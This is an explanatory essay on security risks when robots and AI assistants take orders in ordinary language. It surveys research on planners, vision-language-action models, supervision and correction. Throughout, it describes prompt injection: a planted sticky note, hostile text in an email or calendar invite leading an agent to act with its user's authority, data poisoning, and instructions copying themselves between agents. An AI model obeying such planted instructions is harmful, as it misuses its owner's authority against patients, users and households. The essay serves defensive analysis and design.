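# Security risks of natural-language interfaces for robots and AI assistants

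## How a request in ordinary language becomes an action

A natural-language interface lets people direct a machine with ordinary speech or writing instead of buttons, code or a fixed list of commands. Car navigation systems and smart speakers have had simple ones for years, but these could handle only a narrow range of requests. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text, have greatly widened that range, and many now also accept images and sound. Engineers use them to direct robots in homes, hospitals and factories. They also use them to build assistants, which are programs that act for a user through tools such as email, a calendar, a browser or household devices.

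*Robots That Use Language* (Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that people direct one another by speech every day, whereas keyboards and touch screens require training once a robot's behaviour becomes complex. According to the survey, language works best when users have no training, are under strain, or have their hands and eyes busy. But an intruder doesn't need training either, and anyone whose words reach the machine may try to give it orders.

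Two claims matter to anyone deciding whether a machine should take orders in ordinary language. One is that understanding language lets a machine do more on its own and exposes it to more manipulation. The other is that people need language to supervise such machines safely. Both could be true, and weighing them requires some knowledge of how the machine turns words into action.

### Two requests, step by step

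Suppose a doctor tells a hospital robot, "bring the medicine to the nurse". A speech recogniser turns the sound into text by computing the most likely sequence of words. The text does not show who spoke unless the designers add a separate check of the speaker and pass the result along.

The text then goes to the planner, the part of the robot or assistant that turns a request into a list of actions. The planner is often a language model. Besides the doctor's six words, its input includes the developer's standing instructions, a list of the things the robot can do, and a picture or description of the surroundings. The planner has to match "the medicine" and "the nurse" to a particular package and person, which roboticists call grounding. Tellex and colleagues give the example of a cup: the robot must link the word to a pattern in its camera data and then find a movement that grips and lifts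 the cup. If the cup has water in it, the robot must also keep it upright, though nobody mentioned that. The doctor didn't say which medicine or which nurse, and this ambiguity is a risk even without an attacker.

The resulting plan might be to drive to the dispensary, find the package, grasp it, drive to the nurses' station and hold it out. An action translator rewrites each step in a form that ordinary software accepts, typically a function name and the values the function needs, such as a destination. Developers can often get this form just by asking the language model for it. A sample prompt in Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* lists some objects in an image and asks for their positions as an array with named fields, which another program can read.

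The motor controller comes last. It is conventional software that converts "drive to the nurses' station" into wheel speeds and joint angles many times a second. It may well reject a speed above its limit, but it cannot tell a doctor's order from a visitor's, because by this stage the order is a set of numbers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, divide the whole machine into four layers, from top to bottom: cloud services and data; the algorithms that perceive and decide; the operating system and the software that carries messages between components; and the sensors and motors. Their main point is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. A bad sentence in the planner can make the arm move badly even when every component in between works as designed.

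A mail assistant turns a request into action in much the same way as a robot, but without controlling motors. Suppose a user asks it to find the plumber's latest message and reply with a date for the repair. The language model receives the request and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening a message, reading the calendar, and sending a message. It outputs a call to the search tool. A program outside the model runs the search under the user's login and adds the result to the model's input as more text. The model then outputs a call to open the plumber's message, and the program adds the contents to the input. The same process repeats to read the calendar and send the reply.

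Two features of this loop matter for security. The tools run with the user's authority, no matter what prompted the call, and by halfway through the task the model's input includes several paragraphs written by a stranger.

### Three designs

The oldest design is the fixed command list. The machine matches speech against a short set of phrases, each tied to one action, and ignores everything else. An intruder who shouts one of the phrases may still trigger its action, but no wording can make the machine do something that isn't on the list.

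Roboticists long tried to let robots accept more varied language while keeping their behaviour predictable, by translating sentences into formal logic. In Tellex and colleagues' example, "red block" becomes an expression that picks out every object x for which "x is a block" and "x is red" are both true, and the robot searches its model of the world for a match. "Grab an apple" becomes the condition that "the robot has grabbed an apple" is true at some future moment. Algorithms can turn such formulas into behaviour with guarantees of correctness, but these systems tend to handle poorly any phrasing that their designers did not foresee.

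A language-model planner skips the formal translation and works directly from the user's words, assembling a plan from functions that engineers wrote beforehand. SayCan, an early system, used a language model as a high-level planner, while another, Code as Policies, had the model write small robot programs. Google DeepMind (2025) built its model Gemini Robotics-ER so that roboticists could connect it to the low-level controllers they already had. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a later version as an advance in understanding video, coordinating tools and getting several robots to work together. This design helps defenders because the plan exists as text or function calls before anything moves, so another program or a person can inspect it. How useful that inspection is depends on the functions, since an attacker can do less with "drive to a named room" than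 with "run this code".

A vision-language-action model removes the written plan. It takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs robot movements directly. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that such models share. A visual encoder turns the camera image into a series of numerical vectors. A language model processes these vectors jointly with the words of the instruction. An action decoder turns the outcome into movement commands. In one version, which the system RT-2 introduced, the model generates movements as if they were words, each one standing for a small range of positions or speeds. In the survey's notation, the whole model is a conditional probability:

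π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the robot's action at time t, the o's are everything its cameras and joint sensors have recorded so far, and l is the instruction. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to the actions human demonstrators took in the same situation. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The formula has no term for who gave the instruction. Any written words a camera picks up enter through the o's, and only the model's training determines whether they influence the action. Li and colleagues warn that these systems inherit all the vulnerabilities of the language model they are built on, along with its general knowledge.

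In practice, systems often combine these designs. In a common arrangement, a language-model planner breaks the job into steps, a vision-language-action model carries out each step, and the planner checks whether it succeeded.

### Instructions and information in one stream

Most attacks in this field exploit the fact that a language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the entire sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside text, such as a message from a plumber. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give priority to the developer's and the user's parts. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

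Databases can keep commands separate from the data they act on. When a well-written program looks up a patient by name, it first sends the database a command with a blank for the name. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name through a separate channel. If someone has typed a database command into the name field, the database compares that text with the names on file, finds no match, and does not run it. A program that instead pastes the name directly into the command is open to an attack called SQL injection. Sending the name separately is the standard way to prevent this.

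Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the problem may never be fully solved. Part of the difficulty is that users want what a machine reads to influence what it does. An assistant cannot summarise a message unless the message influences its output, and people often want a machine to follow instructions somebody else wrote. Tellex and colleagues picture a robot that made pancakes from recipes downloaded from the website wikiHow. More recently, XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, included following written instructions in a test of real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, one of the test's sixteen tasks is to carry out a hidden instruction on a red sticky note. A robot earns points for obeying that note, but outside the test a stranger could leave a note with the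 same words to misuse a robot. The two notes would differ only in who wrote them and whether the robot's operator meant the robot to follow them.

### Names for the attacks and for what they damage

A *jailbreak* is an input a user gives a model to make it do something its developers trained or told it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* when the attacker addresses the machine, for example when a visitor on a hospital ward gets a robot to abandon a doctor's errand and run the visitor's instead. It is *indirect* when the model reads, hears or sees the text during its task, for example in a notice on a corridor wall or a paragraph in a plumber's message. The categories overlap, since a visitor may use a jailbreak to get an injected order past the model's refusals. They still call for different remedies, because a jailbreak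 raises the question of whether the machine should perform the action for anyone, while an injected order may request something ordinary, such as opening a door or forwarding a file, and is a problem because the wrong person gave it.

Security researchers named this problem long before language models. They call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The hospital robot is in the same position if it can unlock the dispensary and the visitor cannot. So is the mail assistant, because it can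 read and send everything its owner can.

Security engineers sort possible damage by three goals. *Confidentiality* means that information reaches only those entitled to it. A robot's cameras record patients and rooms, and Feng and colleagues place such privacy-sensitive data in the cloud layer, where a whole fleet of robots may share it. *Integrity* means that nobody can alter the machine's information or behaviour without permission. An attacker can break integrity by feeding false signals to a lidar, the laser sensor that many robots use to detect obstacles, or by giving the robot words that make it take medicine to the wrong bed. *Availability* means that the machine works when people need it. Li and colleagues list "freezing attacks" among the threats to vision-language-action models, and a robot that stands still with the medicine in its gripper is unavailable to the nurse even though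 it has touched nobody.

Security in this sense concerns deliberate attacks, while safety traditionally concerns accidents and random faults. Feng and colleagues argue that for robots the two kinds of failure have largely the same consequences. For example, a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same collision.

### How far such control has come

All this matters more now that language models, which until recently were poor at running robots, have improved. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested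 on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Success varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

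Controlling real hardware is harder. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% success on XDOF's sixteen tasks, as 量子位 reported, though its predecessor had managed only 19.6% two months earlier. Success also depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot's body. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that general models respond slowly between commands, which is a disadvantage wherever a late movement is dangerous.

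Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a specialised model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. A planner model handled the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The 96% success rate is impressive for a working factory but hard to interpret, because the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000.

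The specialised models no longer lead, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system with a dedicated robot-control architecture. The same model could therefore read a user's email and control a robot arm, with the same susceptibility to planted text in both tasks.

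## Why commanding machines in ordinary language adds risk

The case against commanding machines in ordinary language combines three claims that people often conflate. First, an open vocabulary widens the range of tasks a machine will attempt. Second, a vague order gives the machine more autonomy by leaving choices to it. Third, anyone who can speak or write near the machine may be able to command it. These claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

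*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026) makes the case most fully. The paper was written for the Australian Army Research Centre but gives Freestone's views, not the Army's. Its copyright date is 2026, but its notes show that he wrote about software agents in early 2025, when OpenAI had just released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. His judgements about agents' reliability are therefore more dated than his argument about language.

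### Language as a means of control

Freestone starts from biology, defining communication as a sender's attempt to command a receiver, that is, to control its behaviour without direct force. Signals are clearer and more honest when the two sides share interests. Bees have almost no reason to deceive the sisters they direct to pollen, but a threatened cat arches its back to look bigger than it is. Human language developed among people who were sometimes allies and sometimes rivals, so it suits deception as well as honest instruction.

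He then compares four systems by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much the receiver has to know from context.

| System | Complexity | Ambiguity | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal signals | Low: signals do not combine | Usually high, because the two sides compete | None |
| Natural language | High | Varies, but always present | Heavy |
| Military orders | High | Reduced by training and shared interests | Moderate |
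| Programming languages | High | Minimal | None: the programmer supplies everything |

Natural languages and programming languages can both express complicated commands, but natural languages leave more unstated. Freestone illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. Any reader concludes that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. The sentences establish neither point, so a programmer would have to specify both.

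Armies have spent a long time making language more like code. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade as a disaster that followed from a vague order. To prevent such mistakes, soldiers who receive a radio message repeat it word for word, a practice called readback. Officers write orders under fixed headings (situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal), which makes an omission easier to notice. In a back brief, the receiver restates the order in different words, so the sender can also catch a misunderstanding of its purpose. Even so, soldiers rely on shared training to know the intentions that nobody states, such as avoiding casualties. Military researchers have tried to design a "battle management language" that machines could interpret too, but according to Freestone, no language yet works both for people talking to one another and for people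 commanding machines.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a related objection in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), which challenged the assumption that a machine that understood everyday speech would make its user's life easier. He argued that communicating across an interface adds work, so a bad choice of interface can increase the burden on both person and machine, and he noted a growing preference for "narrow interfaces". Formal symbols follow a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense before anyone acts on it. A mistyped command often produces an error message, but a muddled English sentence may sound fine. Dijkstra attributed the ease of everyday speech to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

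Part of his forecast was wrong. He suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use, and guessed that narrowing the interface enough might take a few thousand years. Language models arrived in less than fifty years, and they work without narrowing it. His point about undetected mistakes still holds, because a model will usually find a plausible reading of a muddled order.

However, Dijkstra was concerned with honest mistakes, which are a different problem from attacks. "Unlock the back door" is a clear order, whoever gives it, and SQL injection works in a database language that has almost no ambiguity. Freestone traces both misunderstood and hostile orders to the use of natural language, but better comprehension would prevent only accidents. A machine that understood every sentence perfectly could still obey someone with no authority to give it orders.

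### A wider range of tasks

A machine with a fixed list of ten commands has ten behaviours. If a planner can chain ten functions in any order, with repeats, it can produce 100,000 (10⁵) different five-step sequences. Most would be useless, but some would be sequences that no engineer had considered or tested. Freestone attributes this openness to language being compositional, meaning that speakers can combine known words by known rules into new sentences that listeners still understand.

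Programming languages, like natural languages, are compositional, but they need only a few dozen or a few hundred symbols, according to the Australian Army Research Centre post *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* A machine's range therefore depends on its functions and how freely it may combine them, not on the size of its vocabulary. For example, if a hospital robot has no way to work the dispensary lock, no command will get it inside.

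Freestone lists several ways an agent can turn words into action, which differ greatly in how much they let it do. An agent may fill in a form that another program accepts, such as a route request to a mapping service. It may also write and run code, send messages to people, or operate the user's own computer by clicking and typing. A mapping service can do little except return maps, but an agent operating the user's computer can do nearly anything the user can, except perhaps pass a fingerprint check.

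The first claim therefore holds only for machines with broad functions. But ordinary language does change who can combine a machine's functions. Until recently, only people who could program could make a machine carry out a new sequence of actions. Now a nurse or a visitor can do it with a sentence.

### Decisions a short order leaves open

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "take the rubbish out". The order leaves at least eight decisions open:

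1. which bins to empty
2. whether the cardboard box beside the bin is rubbish
3. whether "out" means the bin in the yard or the kerb
4. when to go
5. which door to unlock
6. whether to lock it again afterwards
7. what to do if the outdoor bin is full
8. whether to put a fresh bag in the kitchen

Now suppose the user has to give the order as a structured command:

`carry_bag(from=kitchen_bin, to=yard_bin, start=now, door=back, relock=yes)`

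The five values specify which bin to empty, where to take the bag, when to do it, which door to use and whether to lock it. The function only moves one bag, so it doesn't take the cardboard box or put in a fresh bag. The only open question is what to do if the outside bin is full, and a conventional program would probably stop there and report an error. The number of open questions falls from eight to one, although someone else might divide the task more finely and get different numbers.

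Some of the eight decisions matter more than others. Forgetting the lock leaves the house unlocked all night, which is much worse than a bin without a fresh bag. A designer could hard-code the two decisions about the door and leave the other six to the robot, which would remove most of the danger and keep most of the convenience.

Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, studied how people fill such gaps. They asked 61 people to instruct a simulated hospital robot, first in their own words and then as a list of steps. About half were told to make sure that a patient had ibuprofen and a doctor had an X-ray file. The others chose their own task. Words that indicate order, such as "then", appeared in 77% of the instructions from people given the outcomes but only 23% of those from people who chose their own task. People who choose their own tasks, as they would at home or at work, thus often leave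 a robot to guess whether the order matters. The comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers ran the two versions one after the other and did not assign people to them at random.

The lists of steps had the opposite fault of too much detail. The researchers' software could remove about half the steps as redundant, and the participants put few of them back. Extra steps can make a robot do the wrong thing. Li and Porfirio describe a robot told to fetch medicine, go to room 1201 and hand the medicine to the patient. If it meets the patient in the corridor, it still goes to the empty room before coming back. Even after the software had tidied the lists, only 21 of 28 achieved both stated outcomes. A user who gives a structured command makes more of the decisions than one who gives a sentence, but may make them badly.

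### Whether vagueness amounts to autonomy

When a command leaves a decision open, the machine gains autonomy only if it makes that decision alone. The designer can instead set a default, or the machine can ask the user. Freestone acknowledges that some systems already ask clarifying questions, and he often prefers this to rigid formats, although asking takes longer.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reply most directly to the claim about autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capabilities. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on demand, while an observer watches the agent plan and decide everything. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which means access to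 tools. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps consulting its user has low autonomy and high agency. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that understands no speech but cleans the same flat every day while its owner is out is more autonomous than a talkative assistant that asks permission before each message.

A machine does not need a natural-language interface to act autonomously, but such an interface may encourage autonomy, because people use ordinary language largely to avoid spelling things out, and every question the machine asks makes it less convenient. Good measurements are scarce. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it involves its user. Such results cannot separate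 the effect of language from that of a stronger model with more tools.

Machines can also resolve ambiguity by gathering more context. A robot with access to the household calendar can look up which evening the bins go out. Freestone points out that tailoring an agent to its users requires more of their data, which puts their privacy at risk. It also creates a security risk, because the calendar includes invitations written by other people, and these could contain instructions that the robot follows.

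### More possible commanders

According to Freestone, the rigidity of conventional software gives it some protection, because it accepts only well-formed commands and only trained operators know how to write them. Machines that accept ordinary language lack this protection.

Requiring a special command syntax never protected machines very well, because anyone can learn the syntax. Knowing how to phrase an order doesn't show that a person is allowed to give it. That takes a login or another identity check, which engineers can put in front of a language model as easily as in front of any other program. If a warehouse robot takes typed orders only from a supervisor's account, a passer-by cannot command it directly, however well it understands English.

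A login protects much less against indirect prompt injection, because the rightful user has already logged in by the time the machine reads the attacker's words. The attacker does not need to be near the machine. Freestone describes two similar routes. In data poisoning, attackers plant text in material that developers later use for training, sometimes just by editing a public page such as a Wikipedia article. In prompt infection, a malicious instruction copies itself from one agent to another, much like a computer virus.

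The problem of mixing orders with information predates language models. Telephone networks once carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, and hobbyists known as phreakers learned to exploit this. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Freestone mentions phreaking as a precedent but thinks language models are more exposed, because the medium is open-ended and amateurs can use it. The comparison both supports and limits the third claim, because the weakness lies in the shared channel, which ordinary language makes far easier to misuse.

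Freestone believes people are better protected than language models. People can trust one another's messages partly because liars face punishment and shame, whereas an army can't punish a language model for lying. He also predicts that people are harder to persuade than current models, though he knew of no direct comparison. People fall for fraudulent emails often enough that the size of any difference is uncertain.

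### Restricted command languages

Many controlled languages fall between everyday English and code. They look like ordinary sentences but limit the words or grammar. Kuhn catalogued 100 of them based on English in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015). He scored each from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity, where simplicity depends on how many pages a complete description of the language would take. English scores 5 on expressiveness and naturalness but 1 on precision and simplicity, and propositional logic, a basic formal language, has the reverse scores. No language scores 5 on all four, and Kuhn thinks none could.

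The intermediate cases are more useful to a designer, but a restriction does little for security unless software rejects input that breaks it. American air traffic controllers have more than 300 fixed sentence patterns and can switch to full English when none of them fits. Kuhn rates their phraseology only 2 for precision, so a human listener still has to do much of the interpreting. Ford's Standard Language, used for assembly instructions, scores 3 for precision and 4 for naturalness. Each sentence begins with a command verb, and a program checks whether it follows the rules. Caterpillar gave up its own simplified English in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the rules in its manuals.

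Users may not mind such limits. Mu and Sarkar (2019), in *Do We Need Natural Language?*, had 16 people solve puzzles with coloured blocks by typing instructions to a program that learned their language as they played. Half could write anything, while the other half could use only 11 words. The program ranked possible meanings, and the player scrolled to the right one. Players limited to 11 words scrolled past fewer meanings on average (7.6 against 12.9), though with so few people this could be chance. These players also reported less effort (49 against 73 on a 100-point scale) and rated their own performance much higher. But the program started with no knowledge of English. A current language model would handle unrestricted wording far better, so the advantage of the short vocabulary would probably shrink.

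In *Hierarchical Semantic Frames for Grounding Language in Robot Control Primitives*, Sheetz, Shannon and colleagues used restricted language to control real robots, including NASA's humanoid Valkyrie. Engineers define each command as a verb with required and optional slots, so "give me the block" and "give me the red block" use the same definition. A command contains either basic movements or other commands, which the software expands until only basic movements remain. The four kinds of basic movement are opening or closing the hand, moving it to a target position, planning footsteps and taking them. For putting, pouring and stirring with 16 household objects, the system needed 18 definitions, whereas an earlier restricted-language system would have needed almost 800. The new system processed commands in about 0.3 seconds on average. The robots could act only on known objects, and a person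 helped to locate these in the scene.

Like a fixed command list, such a system limits what any phrase can do but does not check who is speaking. If a stranger in the room asks Valkyrie to hand over a tool, the request is as valid as if the operator had made it.

A newer approach lets users write freely and imposes the structure afterwards. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites a request in a controlled form, with labelled sections for constraints, data and steps. A separate program then checks the grammar and the variable types. This catches malformed instructions and makes a plan easier to inspect. The approach is weaker as a defence, because the language model may turn a planted order into a well-formed step. The paper's five criteria for judging a conversion, such as faithfulness to the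 user's intent and clarity of structure, do not include resistance to hostile text.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes uses

Freestone would encourage the Army to use language models for low-stakes work such as summarising documents, translating and searching internal databases. He judges the stakes by the harm a failure could cause, using the Australian Defence Force's five-step scale. He counts insignificant and minor consequences as low stakes, and moderate, major and catastrophic ones as high. He says agents should not issue orders, connect directly to command systems, talk to one another or operate a user's computer, and a person should approve any model output that could lead to action outside the system. He treats back briefing as a minimum safeguard, especially for agents that plan or schedule, and recommends structured formats only where they are practical.

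Freestone rejected agents that operate a computer because they were nowhere near reliable enough, and that judgement needs revisiting as models improve. His assumption that somebody will eventually compromise these systems should hold for longer, because a machine can get better at a task without getting better at recognising whose orders to follow. He therefore recommends strict permissions, which limit what a hijacked model can do.

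Classifying machines by task can understate their risk. Summarising a message carries little risk if the program can only display the summary. If it can also send mail or open doors, a hostile sentence in the message may trigger one of those actions instead. A cautious organisation would therefore classify each machine by the most harmful thing its permissions allow, so a robot that takes out the rubbish would be classified by its ability to unlock the back door.

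## Why people may need language to supervise machines

Strict permissions limit the harm a machine can do, but people still have to tell it what to do, watch it work and step in when it goes wrong. Supervisors need to state a goal and its limits, find out what the machine plans to do, correct it partway through, and get a warning when an order is a bad one. Buttons, joysticks and screens handle some of this well. For example, a stop button works better than a spoken command when a robot arm is about to hit someone. Ordinary language may help with the tasks these controls don't cover, though the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others.

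### Stating a goal and its limits

A control panel offers only the choices its designer foresaw. Few panels would have a button for "bring the medicine, but stay out of the east corridor until the cleaners have finished". Shapiro (2006), in *Natural Language Competent Robots*, argues that if a robot understands spoken instructions containing sequences, conditions and repetitions, its user in effect has a full programming language. Speech also helps people who can't use their hands or eyes because of a disability or injury.

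Claire Bonial, a computational linguist at the Army Research Lab, argues against training people to use a short list of commands instead of natural language. She says people often need to talk to robots in combat or rescue, where stress makes it a handicap to be limited to a few learned commands. The lexicographer Orin Hargraves relates her argument in Visual Thesaurus' *Humans and Robots Do Not Communicate Well* and adds that an expensive robot is a poor investment if only a few highly trained people can operate it.

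Hargraves's column mentions no experiment, and some evidence conflicts with its claim. Shapiro describes a 1998 study in which single-word spoken commands helped people steer a robot remotely, but a system that understood whole sentences did not. The sentence system required operators to pause between words, and they were uncomfortable whenever it recognised less than 90% of their speech. Modern speech recognisers don't need these pauses, so the comparison is dated. Still, armies' use of readbacks and fixed order formats suggests that people can keep to set forms of speech under stress with enough practice.

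Bonial's argument is strongest for people with no training. Tellex and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot that meets victims under great stress. Nobody can train a trapped person in advance or issue them a login, so the robot has to listen to strangers, which a security engineer would want to prevent.

*Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models* (Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 understood free-form instructions from disaster-response exercises. Given only the text, GPT-4 classified the instructions more accurately than an older kind of neural network. When the researchers added images from the robot's camera, it did worse and often produced vague or invented answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

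### Orders and descriptions

Supervisors can also give a machine facts and priorities and let it work out its own actions. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works better than giving orders. In its example, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. Each colour and pattern is worth between −2 and 2 points, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour and its pattern. The guide can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2".

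The better choice depends on how many patches of mushrooms the tourist will visit after hearing the advice. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and use it as a measure of autonomy. The value of a piece of advice is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the expected score in the patch the guide can see, and U_future is the expected score in a patch nobody has seen yet. If H is 1, only the visible patch matters. If H is 10, unseen patches make up 90% of the total. An instruction is useless wherever the named mushroom doesn't grow, whereas a description helps wherever its colour or pattern appears. In simulations, instructions were therefore better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones.

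People made much the same choice in an online experiment, in which 99 participants each advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. The researchers then tested a program that used each message to estimate both the guide's values and how long a trip the guide had in mind. It earned an average of 0.94 points in unseen patches, compared with 0.79 for a program that took the messages literally.

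A machine working alone for hours therefore needs to know what matters and what is dangerous, because no list of orders will cover everything it meets. But people may not need free-form language to tell it these things. The participants picked their messages from drop-down menus with only 16 descriptions, so a well-designed settings page might work as well in a domain this small. Descriptions also carry a larger security risk than orders, because a false description can affect every later decision that depends on it rather than a single action.

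### Finding out what the machine intends

A screen can show a robot's planned route, and a light can warn that its arm is about to move. A robot that uses language can also explain why, and answer questions the designer did not expect. Its answers are useful only if they match what controls the machine. Shapiro's group tried to ensure this by having the robot execute the same data structure that represented its understanding of an order. To report the action, the software then added the time to that structure and converted it back into a sentence. The report could be wrong about the outcome, for example if the gripper missed, but it would describe the action the program had run. Language models have no such link between report and action, and the reasoning they write out is not a reliable record of how they reached an action.

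A supervisor can instead inspect the plan. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which GPT-5.1, a language model, turns a user's typed request into a list of named steps for two robot arms, such as picking up a cup or pouring from it. The user can watch the plan in a physics simulation before the real arms carry it out. In a study, 35 people each planned one of three kitchen jobs with three versions of the system. One version hid the steps, so users could only reword their request. Another showed the main steps. The full version also let users open each step, replay it and change details such as where to put the bowl.

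Average ratings of perceived control rose from 3.15 with the hidden plan to 3.50 with the full version, and ratings of transparency rose from 4.34 to 4.77. Showing the steps alone did not significantly change either rating. The full version also took more effort, with a workload score of 37.9, compared with 29.9 for the version that only showed the steps. People revised their plans about seven times with the full version and fewer than four times when the plan was hidden.

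People felt more in control of the robot, but their measured control did not improve. The researchers split each job into three parts, counted how many the user's final plan achieved, and found no significant difference between the versions. A company that asked its staff only how the interface felt would have wrongly concluded that it gave them more control, although a three-point score from 35 people could have missed a modest improvement.

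SHRIMP is also weaker evidence for language than it may appear, because all three versions accepted ordinary language and the ratings rose when the researchers added structured controls. One participant found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it in words, and six complained that similar requests produced different plans.

### Correcting a robot during a task

The evidence for spoken correction is better. In Shi, Hu and colleagues' *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), one model takes camera images and outputs a short instruction about every four seconds, and a second model turns the instruction into arm movements. If the robot goes wrong, a person can say "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". The software passes this correction to the second model in place of the first model's instruction.

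The researchers tested the system on three two-armed tasks, with 20 trials for each evaluation. Corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points across the stages of packing a plastic bag, by 30 to 45 points in making trail mix, and by 15 to 25 points in cleaning a plate. Without corrections, the robot never got all three items into the bag. The people who corrected it had no background in robotics or computer science.

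Buttons could hardly have replaced spoken instructions, since the training data for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different ones. When the researchers replaced the sentences with arbitrary codes, the robot performed worse. They suspect this was because the codes, unlike the wording, didn't show which instructions were similar.

The software also saved the corrections and used them to retrain the planner, which then did 15 to 45 points better on its own, depending on the task and stage. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to make the same correction every day. But a mistaken or hostile correction picked up by the microphone near the robot could also keep affecting the planner after someone spoke it.

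Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, combined speech with a joystick, which leaves less to the voice. A joystick has two axes, while a robot hand can move in three directions and turn in three more. Operators normally have to keep switching between modes to cover all six. In this system, the latest sentence determines what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, pushing it sideways tilts the hand. The calculation is simple:

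a = B × z

Here z is the pair of numbers from the joystick, and a is the six numbers that describe the hand's movement. B is a table of numbers that converts z into a. The software computes B from the sentence and, where relevant, from the positions of the robot and the objects. When nobody is touching the joystick, z is zero, so the hand does not move. A stranger's voice could therefore change which way the arm moves when the operator pushes the joystick, but could not make the arm move without that push.

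Twelve university students each tried this system on three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a book on a shelf. They also tried a joystick system that took only an initial instruction, and a robot that worked from the instruction alone. Success rates for grasping, moving the object and finishing the task were all significantly higher with spoken corrections, and the students preferred this system on six of seven survey questions, so both measured and perceived control improved.

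The system interpreted each sentence separately, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". "Rotate" was ambiguous because some people meant it from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. Some participants used corrections for most of the task, moving the arm along one axis at a time, which is little better than ordinary remote control.

### Robots that ask when unsure

Supervisors can't watch every movement, so a machine that knows when to ask them something is valuable. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a method called KnowNo for this. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds one plastic bowl and one metal one. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives a confidence score to each. The robot keeps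 the set of options

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

where x is the situation, y is an option and f is the model's confidence in it. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks the person to choose.

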